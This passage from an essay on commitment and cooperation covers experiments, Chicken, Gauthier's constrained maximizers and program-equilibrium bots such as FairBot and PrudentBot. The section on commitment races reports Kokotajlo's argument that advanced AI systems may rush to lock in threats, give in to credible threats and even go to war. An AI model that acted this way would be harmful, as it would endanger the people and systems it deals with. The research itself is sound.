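Huck and Müller tested the question on students in Berlin, who played anonymously and never met the same opponent twice. Followers saw the leader's choice through a signal that was wrong either 1 or 10 per cent of the time. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders made the commitment in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly trusted the signals, acting against only 16 of the 212 that indicated commitment.

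The cost of observing a move can matter as much as errors do. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed that in many standard games the leader loses his advantage if the follower has to pay even a little to see what he has done, because she won't pay to look if she is certain what she will find. They also found that the advantage returns if players are less than fully rational.

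Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think that results like Bagwell's are unlikely to hold outside theory, because they require the follower to be certain what the leader will do. Real followers are unsure of a leader's preferences, beliefs and rationality, so they have a reason to look and to act on what they see. This seems right for the farmers, since people differ in how well they keep their word. It also fits the experiment, in which followers could not be certain what strangers would do.

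### How a perfect predictor can lose

In the two-firm example, the follower gets 2 if she can see the leader's output and 6 if she can't. She loses those 4 points because the leader knows she will see his output and adjust to it. The information itself does her no harm, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out, following the game theorist Abraham Neyman. If she could see the leader's output without his knowing that she could, he would keep to his normal output and she would still get 6.

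A perfect predictor can lose for the same reason. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a game that Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein took up in 2015. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise, neither gets anything. The machine can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and expects it to adjust to whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The machine's best reply is 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

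The human can't simulate the machine, but he knows it will make the best reply to his number, so each side can predict what the other will write. If the machine had visibly committed itself to writing 5 whatever he wrote, his best choice would have been 5 too. But it would then get nothing from anyone who had already settled on 9.

The human can gain from being predictable even if the machine is sometimes wrong. Suppose the total can be at most 3 dollars, and the human is choosing between 1 and 2. If he writes 1, he is sure to get a dollar. If he writes 2, he gets 2 dollars when the machine predicts this and writes 1, and nothing when it wrongly predicts 1 and writes 2. So he does better on average by writing 2 if the machine is right more than half the time.

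The post presents this smaller game as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, but several readers replied that it is closer to Chicken. One remarked that even a rock resting on the accelerator can beat an intelligent driver at Chicken. The machine loses the smaller game because its best reply to a greedy demand is to give way, which a selfish predictor never does in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma.

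### Commitment races

If the driver who can't swerve has the advantage, both drivers will want to be that driver. In *The Commitment Races problem*, which is about advanced AI systems, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences, and don't care how a situation came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. This makes each agent hurry to commit, but if two drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

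Suppose each driver in Chicken can discard his steering wheel before the game, without seeing whether the other has done so. If only one does, he gets 5 points and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 0. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, in which each expects 1.67. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver discards his wheel about 77 per cent of the time, and both do so 59 per cent of the time. Each expects 1.15 points, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

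In Kokotajlo's account of such a race, an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so which agent counts as "first" can depend on what each one knows as well as on when it commits. This gives each agent a reason to commit before it learns much about the others, or even before it has thought very hard. Each gains by committing early, even though all of them would be better off if everyone took longer to think.

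The problem can arise even when both sides mean well. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullies. They disagree slightly about what division is fair, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. By the time they meet, neither can back down, and they go to war.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that such disasters are rare among people. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He also thought that concern for reputation might restrain AI systems less. He was not certain that the problem was serious, and his argument applies most directly to agents who ignore history.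 An agent who refuses on principle to reward threats gives others less reason to make them, but the example of the two fair-minded systems shows that such refusals can also conflict.

### Waiting, and making conflict cheaper

One remedy is for both drivers to wait and see what the other has done before committing, so that they cannot both throw away their steering wheels without knowing the other's choice. But a driver who waits alone gets 1 while the other gets 5, so each needs some assurance that the other will wait too.

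A player might instead make a commitment that lapses if it turns out to conflict with another player's. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that can each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could agree to withdraw its demand if the two conflict. But a system that is known to withdraw gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a demand it can't take back.

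The agenda is mainly about another approach, *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes to how players bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. The players don't have to agree on what is fair. They keep their original demands but make failure to agree less damaging. For example, they might bind themselves to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or a player might give the agent that bargains for it a *surrogate goal*, an extra concern that others can threaten instead of what the player really values. The agent must give in to these threats as readily as it would have to the original ones, so that nobody loses bargaining power.

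Chicken shows why the demands have to stay the same. Suppose the drivers fit bumpers that raise the value of a collision from 0 to 0.9 for each of them. If they still swerve one time in three, each driver's expected payoff rises from 1.67 to 2.07. But a collision is now only slightly worse than being the only one to swerve, so in the new equilibrium each driver swerves only about one time in twenty-one and has an expected payoff of 1.10, which is less than before the bumpers.

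A player may therefore refuse to take part unless he can be sure that the other won't become more aggressive as a result. One proposed safeguard requires each player to make the same demands he would have made if the other had refused to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) gave conditions under which players would each choose to take part, but some are hard to meet. For instance, the players must commit independently, and each must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Such verification is easiest between programs that can read each other's code.

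Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt and have to bargain over that too. According to the Center, surrogate goals arguably work only if players adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A player who already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against it, so he has a reason not to inflate his demands. If he sets his demands first, he has no stake in those later threats and may demand more. Rushing to commit may therefore rule out the surrogate goal that would have made his commitment less dangerous.

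## Does it pay to be visibly disposed to cooperate?

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier argued that a person can bind herself through her character, much as a driver can bind himself by throwing away his steering wheel, and that she will do better than selfish people if others can see enough of that character. He was answering the Fool, who asks in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it pays. Hobbes thought that only a powerful sovereign could make people keep their word, but according to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier believed that they could reason their way to keeping it.

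### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier's *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she believes share her disposition and defects against everyone else. His *straightforward maximizer* chooses whatever gives him the highest payoff each time. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, expects both to play tit-for-tat in a repeated dilemma, so they can be hard to tell apart when they expect to meet again. But only the constrained maximizer would cooperate in the last round, and only with someone she expects to be like her. She gives up 2 points by doing so, because nobody can punish her for defecting in that round.

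A constrained maximizer recovers the loss because more people will cooperate with her. If everyone can see each other's dispositions, she gets 3 with other constrained maximizers and 1 with straightforward maximizers, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 with everyone. He would get 5 by defecting against a constrained maximizer who cooperated, but none of them will cooperate with him. In McClennen's account, her disposition improves her opportunities but not the choices she makes once she has them.

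Gauthier considered two arguments about whether a player benefits from being disposed to cooperate. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) distinguishes them by what they assume about other people. If others are equally likely to cooperate whatever a player's disposition, a straightforward maximizer does better than a constrained maximizer, who is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate. If others' cooperation depends on her disposition, the constrained maximizer can do better. The first assumption suits opaque players, whose dispositions others cannot see, and the second suits transparent players, whose dispositions are visible.

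When two constrained maximizers meet, each one's move depends on the other's. The philosopher Peter Danielson found a way round this difficulty for computer programs. Gauthier simply assumes in his calculation that constrained maximizers will cooperate if they recognise each other.

### How well they must read each other

Real people are at best translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions, but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and suppose everyone else is a rival. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a rival, the rival fools and exploits her with probability q; otherwise both defect.

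A constrained maximizer always starts from the P that mutual defection would give her. She gains R − P when she and one of her own kind recognise each other, and loses P − S when a rival fools her. She therefore expects

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S).

A rival gains T − P when he fools a constrained maximizer, so he expects

P + rq(T − P).

Her disposition pays better than his when

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

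With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if p is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 0.016 |

The ratio has to be above 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, because a rival gains 4 points by fooling one of them, while two of them gain only 2 each by cooperating. The required ratio rises steeply when constrained maximizers are rare, because they then meet mostly rivals and need the gains from a few successful partnerships to make up for their losses. A lone constrained maximizer among rivals has no partners, so she loses if she ever makes a mistake.

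*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that constrained maximizers do better than their rivals only if their chance of cooperating is large enough to outweigh what they lose when rivals exploit them. This corrects an earlier essay, in which Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers do better simply because they have some chance of cooperating and their rivals have none.

The calculation leaves out a mistake that constrained maximizers can make with each other. One may recognise the other without being recognised in return, so she cooperates and gets 0 while her partner defects and gets 5. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added such accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument. With the standard payoffs, it helps constrained maximizers on average. Suppose each independently recognises the other with a probability of 0.8. In 32 per cent of their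 meetings, just one of them cooperates, and they average 2.5 points each, compared with 1 if both had defected. In an evenly divided population, they could then let rivals fool them 35 per cent of the time and still come out ahead, compared with 26 per cent if those meetings had ended in mutual defection. In a dilemma where T + S is less than 2P, the same mistakes would lower their average.

### A conscience that shows

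The economist Robert Frank reached a similar conclusion by considering emotions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observed that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Economists usually take tastes as given, but in Frank's model they develop according to how well they help people solve problems that require committing to actions that will later look unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those that conventional models of rational choice assume.

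A conscience is a taste of this kind. Suppose a player feels guilty if she defects against someone who cooperates, and would give up more than 2 points to avoid that guilt. She would rather cooperate for 3 points than defect for 5, so she is an ally. She needs no further commitment, because when the time comes she will want to do what she said she would.

A cooperator's conscience doesn't benefit her if nobody can detect it. A defector in her place gets 5 where she gets 3, and 1 where she gets 0. Her conscience helps only if it attracts partners who would otherwise have avoided her, so it must be visible and hard for people without one to fake. A blush is a better sign of conscience than a promise because few people can blush at will.

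### Mimics and the cost of checking

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the weakness of such signs with a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to cooperate with others who have one. The carriers do well until an individual appears that has the beard but not the tendency to cooperate.

Suppose that half of a population is honest. Honest people carry a visible sign, deal only with others who carry it, and cooperate when they deal. If either party refuses to deal, both get 1 point. An honest person expects 2 points, and a dishonest person without the sign gets 1. A dishonest person who fakes the sign expects 3 points, minus whatever he loses by faking it. If he loses less than 1 point, he does better than the honest, so mimics will spread and the sign will become less reliable. Trusting it is worthwhile only while more than a third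 of the people who carry it are honest.

Honest people can protect themselves by looking more closely, perhaps by asking around or talking for longer. Suppose every dishonest person can now fake the sign without losing any points, but an honest person can give up 0.2 points to run a check that exposes any mimic.

| Share who are honest | Honest person who trusts everyone | Honest person who checks | Dishonest person if the honest all trust | Dishonest person if the honest all check |
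|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1 |

When half the population is honest, it is worth checking whether a partner is honest too. Mimics then get only 1 point, so honesty spreads. When nine in ten are honest, checking loses more points than it saves, so honest people stop doing it. Mimics then score much higher than honest people, and honesty declines. The population settles at 80 per cent honest, with about 56 per cent of honest people checking, because both types then expect 2.4 points. If a check took 0.5 points instead, the honest share would settle at half.

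Neither the honest nor the dishonest can take over completely, because people grow careless when dishonesty is rare and careful when it is common. This balance depends on having enough honest people to begin with. If fewer than one in ten are honest in this example, even checking isn't worthwhile, so an honest person does best to refuse everyone and her conscience gains her nothing.

### The fear of being read

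A selfish player without a conscience may also cooperate if she thinks the other player can detect her intentions. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) consider a player who intends to cooperate and wonders whether to switch to defecting. She believes that if she switches, the other player will notice with probability α and defect too, and that if he notices nothing, he will cooperate with probability β.

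If she keeps to her plan, she expects 3β points. If she switches, the chance that he cooperates falls to (1 − α)β, so she expects 1 + 4(1 − α)β. She therefore does at least as well by cooperating when

α ≥ (1 + β)/(4β).

If she is certain that he intends to cooperate, she cooperates only if she thinks defecting would carry at least a one in two chance of giving herself away. If she thinks he is as likely to defect as to cooperate, that chance has to be at least three in four. If she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is below one in three, she defects even if she is sure he would notice. Capraro and Halpern use a simpler version of the dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, and their condition for cooperating is αβb ≥ c.

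The threshold of one half is lower than the 5/7 accuracy a matcher needs to make cooperation worthwhile. A matcher sometimes mistakes a cooperator for a defector, whereas this player fears only being caught defecting.

Her cooperation depends on what she believes, whether or not anyone can really read her. Capraro and Halpern need this feature to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where players sit at computers and cannot see each other. They argue that people learn in everyday life to expect others to notice a change of plan, and bring this expectation into the laboratory, where it is arguably out of place. In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2016, they cite evidence from Gilovich and colleagues that people overestimate how visible their feelings are. Liars, for example, think their lies are easier to detect than they really are.

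The model correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is higher. That is weak support by itself, since a player who simply liked helping others might behave the same way, but Capraro and Halpern argue that most competing theories fail to predict all the patterns found in experiments on this and similar games. The model also assumes that the player initially intends to cooperate. If she intended to defect from the start, there would be no change of plan for the other player to detect.

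If a player cooperates because she wrongly believes others can detect her disposition, she gives up points and gains nothing in return. In Gauthier's and Frank's accounts, a disposition to cooperate benefits a player because other people can actually detect it, so her belief that they can is not enough.

### Can people read strangers?

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment in which people met briefly before predicting each other's choices. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, count it as one of only three studies that clearly support the idea that people can predict cooperation, and list twelve others with mixed or negative results. In all three, the predictors had some personal contact with the people they judged. A conversation may reveal more than a photograph, but the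 participants also came from the same community, so they may have known each other already or shared local norms.

Schniter and Shields avoided this problem by separating the players from the judges. They filmed 94 students at an American university just before they chose whether to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. If both chose to split, each got $5. If only one tried to take it all, that student got $10 and the partner got nothing. If both tried, neither got anything. The students knew that they would play at least two rounds with the same partner.

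The judges, 422 people recruited online from around the world, guessed what each of the 94 students did in the first round and earned more for accurate guesses. One group saw only an identification number for each student, a second saw the student's gender, a third a photograph, and a fourth a silent video two or three seconds long.

In the first round, 74.5 per cent of the students cooperated. The judges correctly identified 59.8 per cent of the cooperators and 44.8 per cent of the defectors, so they were right about 56 per cent of the time overall. Someone who guessed that every student would cooperate would have been right 74.5 per cent of the time. The judges did worse because they expected too many defectors.

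By a measure that allows for such bias, all the groups of judges except the one with only numbers did better than chance. But in the first round, photographs and videos helped no more than the gender label did. Women cooperated 86 per cent of the time and men 61 per cent, and the judges had expected women to cooperate more. They seem to have recognised a difference between women and men rather than the dispositions of individuals.

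With the payoffs in this game, Gauthier's argument requires p/q to be greater than 2. The judges correctly identified 59.8 per cent of cooperators but also mistook 55.2 per cent of defectors for cooperators, a ratio of less than 1.1. The true ratio would be even lower, because p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other. The comparison is rough, since the judges never met the students, and some students may have cooperated in the first round only because they expected a second. Still, it suggests that a glance at a stranger's face is a poor basis for trusting him.

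The judges then learned what each student and his partner had done in the first round, and guessed what he would do in the second. All four groups became more accurate, and the groups that could see the students' faces now had an advantage. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* remarks that many of Gauthier's interpreters think he is describing people who meet more than once. That reading makes his assumption about translucency more plausible, because people can judge each other by what they have done. But it weakens his claim to have justified cooperation in a single game, since a player with a reputation to protect has selfish reasons to cooperate.

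### Choosing a disposition

Even if people can read each other well enough, critics doubt that Gauthier compared the two dispositions fairly. He asked which disposition a player should choose if everyone else's is fixed. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, pointed out that a player may think other people's dispositions depend on his own. For instance, friends shape each other's characters, so someone who turns himself into a rival may turn his friends into rivals too.

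Sobel also gave an example with three transparent players. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and the third, Level, is a straightforward maximizer. Row and Column know that Level will defect, but they still cooperate because each gets 3 by doing so. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, he would defect, Column would then defect as well, and Row would get only 2. So Row should remain a constrained maximizer. Level, meanwhile, gains by defecting against two people who cooperate anyway. Gauthier had said that cooperation breaks down unless cooperators exclude rivals from its benefits, but in this example it continues even though Level benefits. Gauthier's conclusion is safer with two players, because a rival then can't benefit from cooperation between others.

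Franssen objected that the argument works only for a single newcomer to a population whose members follow fixed rules and don't choose them rationally. If two rational players each choose a disposition, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The difficulty arises even when they read each other fairly well. Suppose that p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, and that each player chooses a disposition without knowing the other's choice.

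| | Column becomes a constrained maximizer | Column becomes a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Row becomes a constrained maximizer** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Row becomes a rival** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. Row should become a constrained maximizer only if he thinks the chance that Column will is greater than one in five. Column has to make the same estimate about Row, and neither can work out from the game what the other will choose.

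*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that players need to know more than Gauthier suggested. Each must be able to detect the other's disposition, and they must have common knowledge of how well each can do this, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Otherwise a constrained maximizer who has correctly identified another may still defect because she doubts the other has identified her.

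These objections weaken Frank's argument less, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a conscience. If parents instil a conscience or natural selection favours it, the case Franssen thought special, that of a newcomer among rule-followers, is the ordinary one.

### When the time comes to act

A constrained maximizer who has convinced her partner that she will cooperate could still get 5 points by defecting. Binmore doubts that people can bind themselves by willpower alone, and that others can tell when they have. His first doubt concerns what a disposition is, and MacIntosh found two incompatible answers in Gauthier's book (*Two Gauthiers?*, 1989).

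A disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes a person cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Her partner can then rely on her, but MacIntosh doubted that she would be acting voluntarily or rationally, as Gauthier claimed she would. Or the disposition might be a preference for cooperating with like-minded people over gaining the extra 2 points. She then cooperates freely, but nothing is constraining her, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh thought this second interpretation fitted most of what Gauthier wrote. It makes the constrained maximizer much like Frank's player with a conscience.

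As a third defence of her, Gauthier sometimes held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. MacIntosh replied that this defence undermines itself. Suppose her disposition has already led the other player to cooperate, and it is now her turn. She would gain by replacing it with a disposition to defect. By Gauthier's own standard, that new disposition is now the rational one to adopt, so defecting is rational.

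It seems the disposition must be permanent, since nobody would trust an agent who could drop it at will. MacIntosh agreed that she has good reason to *want* a permanent disposition, but he thought she would still be acting irrationally when she cooperated, even though she had been rational to make herself that way. His objection matters a great deal to Gauthier's claim that morality is rational. It matters less to whether the disposition benefits her, because a permanent and visible mechanism would win partners even if the acts it produced were irrational. It is harder to say whether people can make the disposition permanent merely by resolving to cooperate.

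McClennen thought that a rational person could keep to such a resolution without a mechanism. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out because he chose it. When his turn comes, he prefers to cooperate, because his preferences between actions depend on the plan they belong to as well as on their outcomes. He also does this for his own benefit, not as a sacrifice for the group. If others can see what he is like, they will not cooperate with someone who would take the 5 points, so he can only choose between plans that lead to 3 and plans that lead to 1. McClennen concluded that rational players who know each other to be rational owe it to *themselves* to cooperate.

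Whether this argument persuades someone probably depends on their view of Newcomb's problem, because the resolute chooser gives up 2 points when he can no longer affect what the other player does. A defender of resolute choice also has to explain how people come to have preferences that hold firm under temptation.

McClennen set aside cases in which no resolution is needed. Suppose each player announces a move and may revise it after hearing the other's, and a referee carries out the moves only when neither player wants to change. A player who switches to defecting will see the other switch too, so neither can defect alone. Two rivals would cooperate under these rules, so their cooperation would not be evidence that they are disposed to constrain themselves.

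### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier defended *Morals by Agreement* against its critics for several years. By 1993, according to Uzan-Milofsky, he had given up some of its main points, though he still believed that rational people could reason their way to morality. He decided that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start, and that a theory of rational cooperation should try to solve an assurance game (also called a stag hunt). He also stopped describing rationality as maximizing one's own payoff, and adopted an approach close to McClennen's resolute choice.

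This was a large concession, because in a stag hunt a visible disposition only has to remove doubt. It doesn't have to overcome the 2 extra points that make the prisoner's dilemma difficult. Uzan-Milofsky doubted that the new theory succeeded either. It asks people to aim at mutual advantage instead of their own, and she argued that this assumes from the start the impartial morality that Gauthier had hoped to derive from self-interest. She expected most people to follow their own advantage when the two conflicted.

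## Can players who read each other's decision rules cooperate without being exploited?

Gauthier's constrained maximizers have to judge each other's dispositions from outward signs, but one computer program can read the whole text of another. In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's text as input and chooses a move, and the players get the usual payoffs.

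Each player chooses which program to submit. If neither player could do better by submitting a different one, the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a term that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

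A program runs as written, so a player who reads it can predict how it will act, and its author is committed to that behavior in a way that Hume's farmers, who could break their promises, were not.

### From metagames to programs

Before program games, Nigel Howard's theory of *metagames*, published in 1971, had already let one player respond to the other's rule. Suppose Column picks one of the four rules for a second mover (always cooperate, always defect, match, or do the opposite), and Row picks a policy that sets a move for each rule. If Row's policy is to cooperate when Column matches and defect otherwise, Column gets 3 by matching, 1 by always defecting and 0 with either of the other rules. Row gets 3 by cooperating with a player who matches and would get 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only because Row responds to Column's rule while Column responds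 just to Row's move. If both respond to rules, each may need to know the other's move before choosing its own.

Comparing texts avoids this circle, since a program can do it without predicting anything. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each proposed the identity test in the 1980s and that Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. Binmore had also imagined players as programs that exchange their texts before a game, but he still considered cooperation in the dilemma irrational. He thought a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play, not just play well against copies of himself.

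Danielson gave his computer versions of Gauthier's agents the ability to read each other's decision rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the strategy he favoured, *reciprocal cooperation*: cooperate if the other player would match whichever move you made, and otherwise defect. This rule doesn't require the other player to be a copy, but it becomes circular again when two reciprocal cooperators meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's.

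The identity test has the opposite weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program using this test will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment in the code. So two players who want to cooperate must agree on every character of their code in advance. A program could include a list of other programs to accept, but its author would have to choose them beforehand. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

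### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do. It can't do this by running the opponent's program, because if the opponent does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, without end. Barasz and colleagues had their programs look for proofs instead. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

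Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for a statement S, it can also prove S.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument goes as follows.

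1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first FairBot will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so both are true.
4. The system can prove step 3 from the texts of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

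Vladimir Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished draft. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) sketches why the programs cooperate despite the circularity. The argument uses the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate." If the sentence had a proof, the programs could add a few lines to it to get a proof that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. This reasoning shows that if the sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate. Since that is the sentence itself, the reasoning proves it, and the programs do cooperate.

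The two FairBots don't defect, because each defects only when it finds no proof that the other will cooperate. They can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, or even use different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common.

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will too. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows this in two parts, that the programs cooperate with each other and that neither player can gain by replacing his program. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets 1 instead of 3.

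### Defecting against those who always cooperate

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to get the extra 2 points. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against *DefectBot*, a program that always defects.

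CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. A second PrudentBot passes because it could never prove that DefectBot will cooperate, and so would defect against it. The two PrudentBots then cooperate with each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that applied to two FairBots.

PrudentBot runs its second test with an extra axiom, which states that its original axioms are consistent. To prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, it must show that the original axioms don't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to rule out inconsistency. It needs the extra axiom to do this because, by Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

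This table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays each of the others. *CliqueBot* cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

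PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program here against every opponent except CliqueBot. Being readable protects a player from exploitation only if its cooperation is conditional. CooperateBot is the easiest of the five programs to read, yet it scores 0 against three of them. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would also defect against it, because CooperateBot would cooperate whatever the reciprocal cooperator did.

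PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this type whose choice depends only on how its opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can't distinguish them on that basis. The trader's regular customer had the same difficulty telling which rule the trader followed.

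FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, while PrudentBot exploits it. Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting such an opponent isn't necessarily wrong, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect his friends. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital but didn't, so he is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that cooperates. Yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Which of the two programs a player should submit therefore depends on whether he cares about anything besides his own points.

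No program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. PrudentBot would also do badly against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues thought such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of the best program.

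### Cooperation by simulation

Programs can also simulate each other if they have some way to stop. In an approach Oesterheld proposed in 2019, a program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and makes the same move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that was simulating it copies that move, and so does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. With ε at 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs.

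If the opponent always defects, the program usually detects this by simulation and defects too, for 1 point. One time in twenty it cooperates without running the simulation and gets 0. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.95 instead of 1, and the defector's is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.2. The program can thus be exploited slightly, but the defector would have got 3 by cooperating. A lower ε reduces the loss but lengthens the simulation. At 0.001, the program loses a thousandth of a point, but a chain of simulations takes a thousand runs on average.

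ε also can't be too high. If it is above one third, a player can gain by submitting a program that defects occasionally, because the other program too often cooperates without checking.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a problem that arises with more than two players. If each program simulates two opponents, every run starts 1.9 further runs on average when ε is 0.05, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. One remedy is for each program to simulate only one opponent, picked at random.

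The post mainly describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations. The goal was a program that cooperates with any "nice" opponent, meaning one that won't exploit a player it believes will cooperate. The first version ran the opponent against CooperateBot to see what the opponent would do. An opponent could easily fool this version by detecting that it was playing a program that ignores its input, cooperating with that program, and defecting in the real game. PrudentBot also tests its opponent on a simple program, but it can't be exploited this way because it also requires a proof of how the opponent will play against PrudentBot itself.

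The second version edited the opponent's code, replacing any simulation of the tester with "cooperate", and then checked whether the opponent could still defect. This works on the ε program, which can defect only as a result of that simulation. It fails when the tester meets a copy of itself, because the copy inspects its opponent instead of simulating it. There is then nothing to replace, so the check is inconclusive and both defect.

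The tester can also lose to an opponent that simulates the other player for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The tester correctly judges this opponent nice and cooperates, but in the real game the opponent may run out of time and defect. The ε program can lose in the same way, and so can any program that must be understood quickly to win cooperation.

### Paying to simulate

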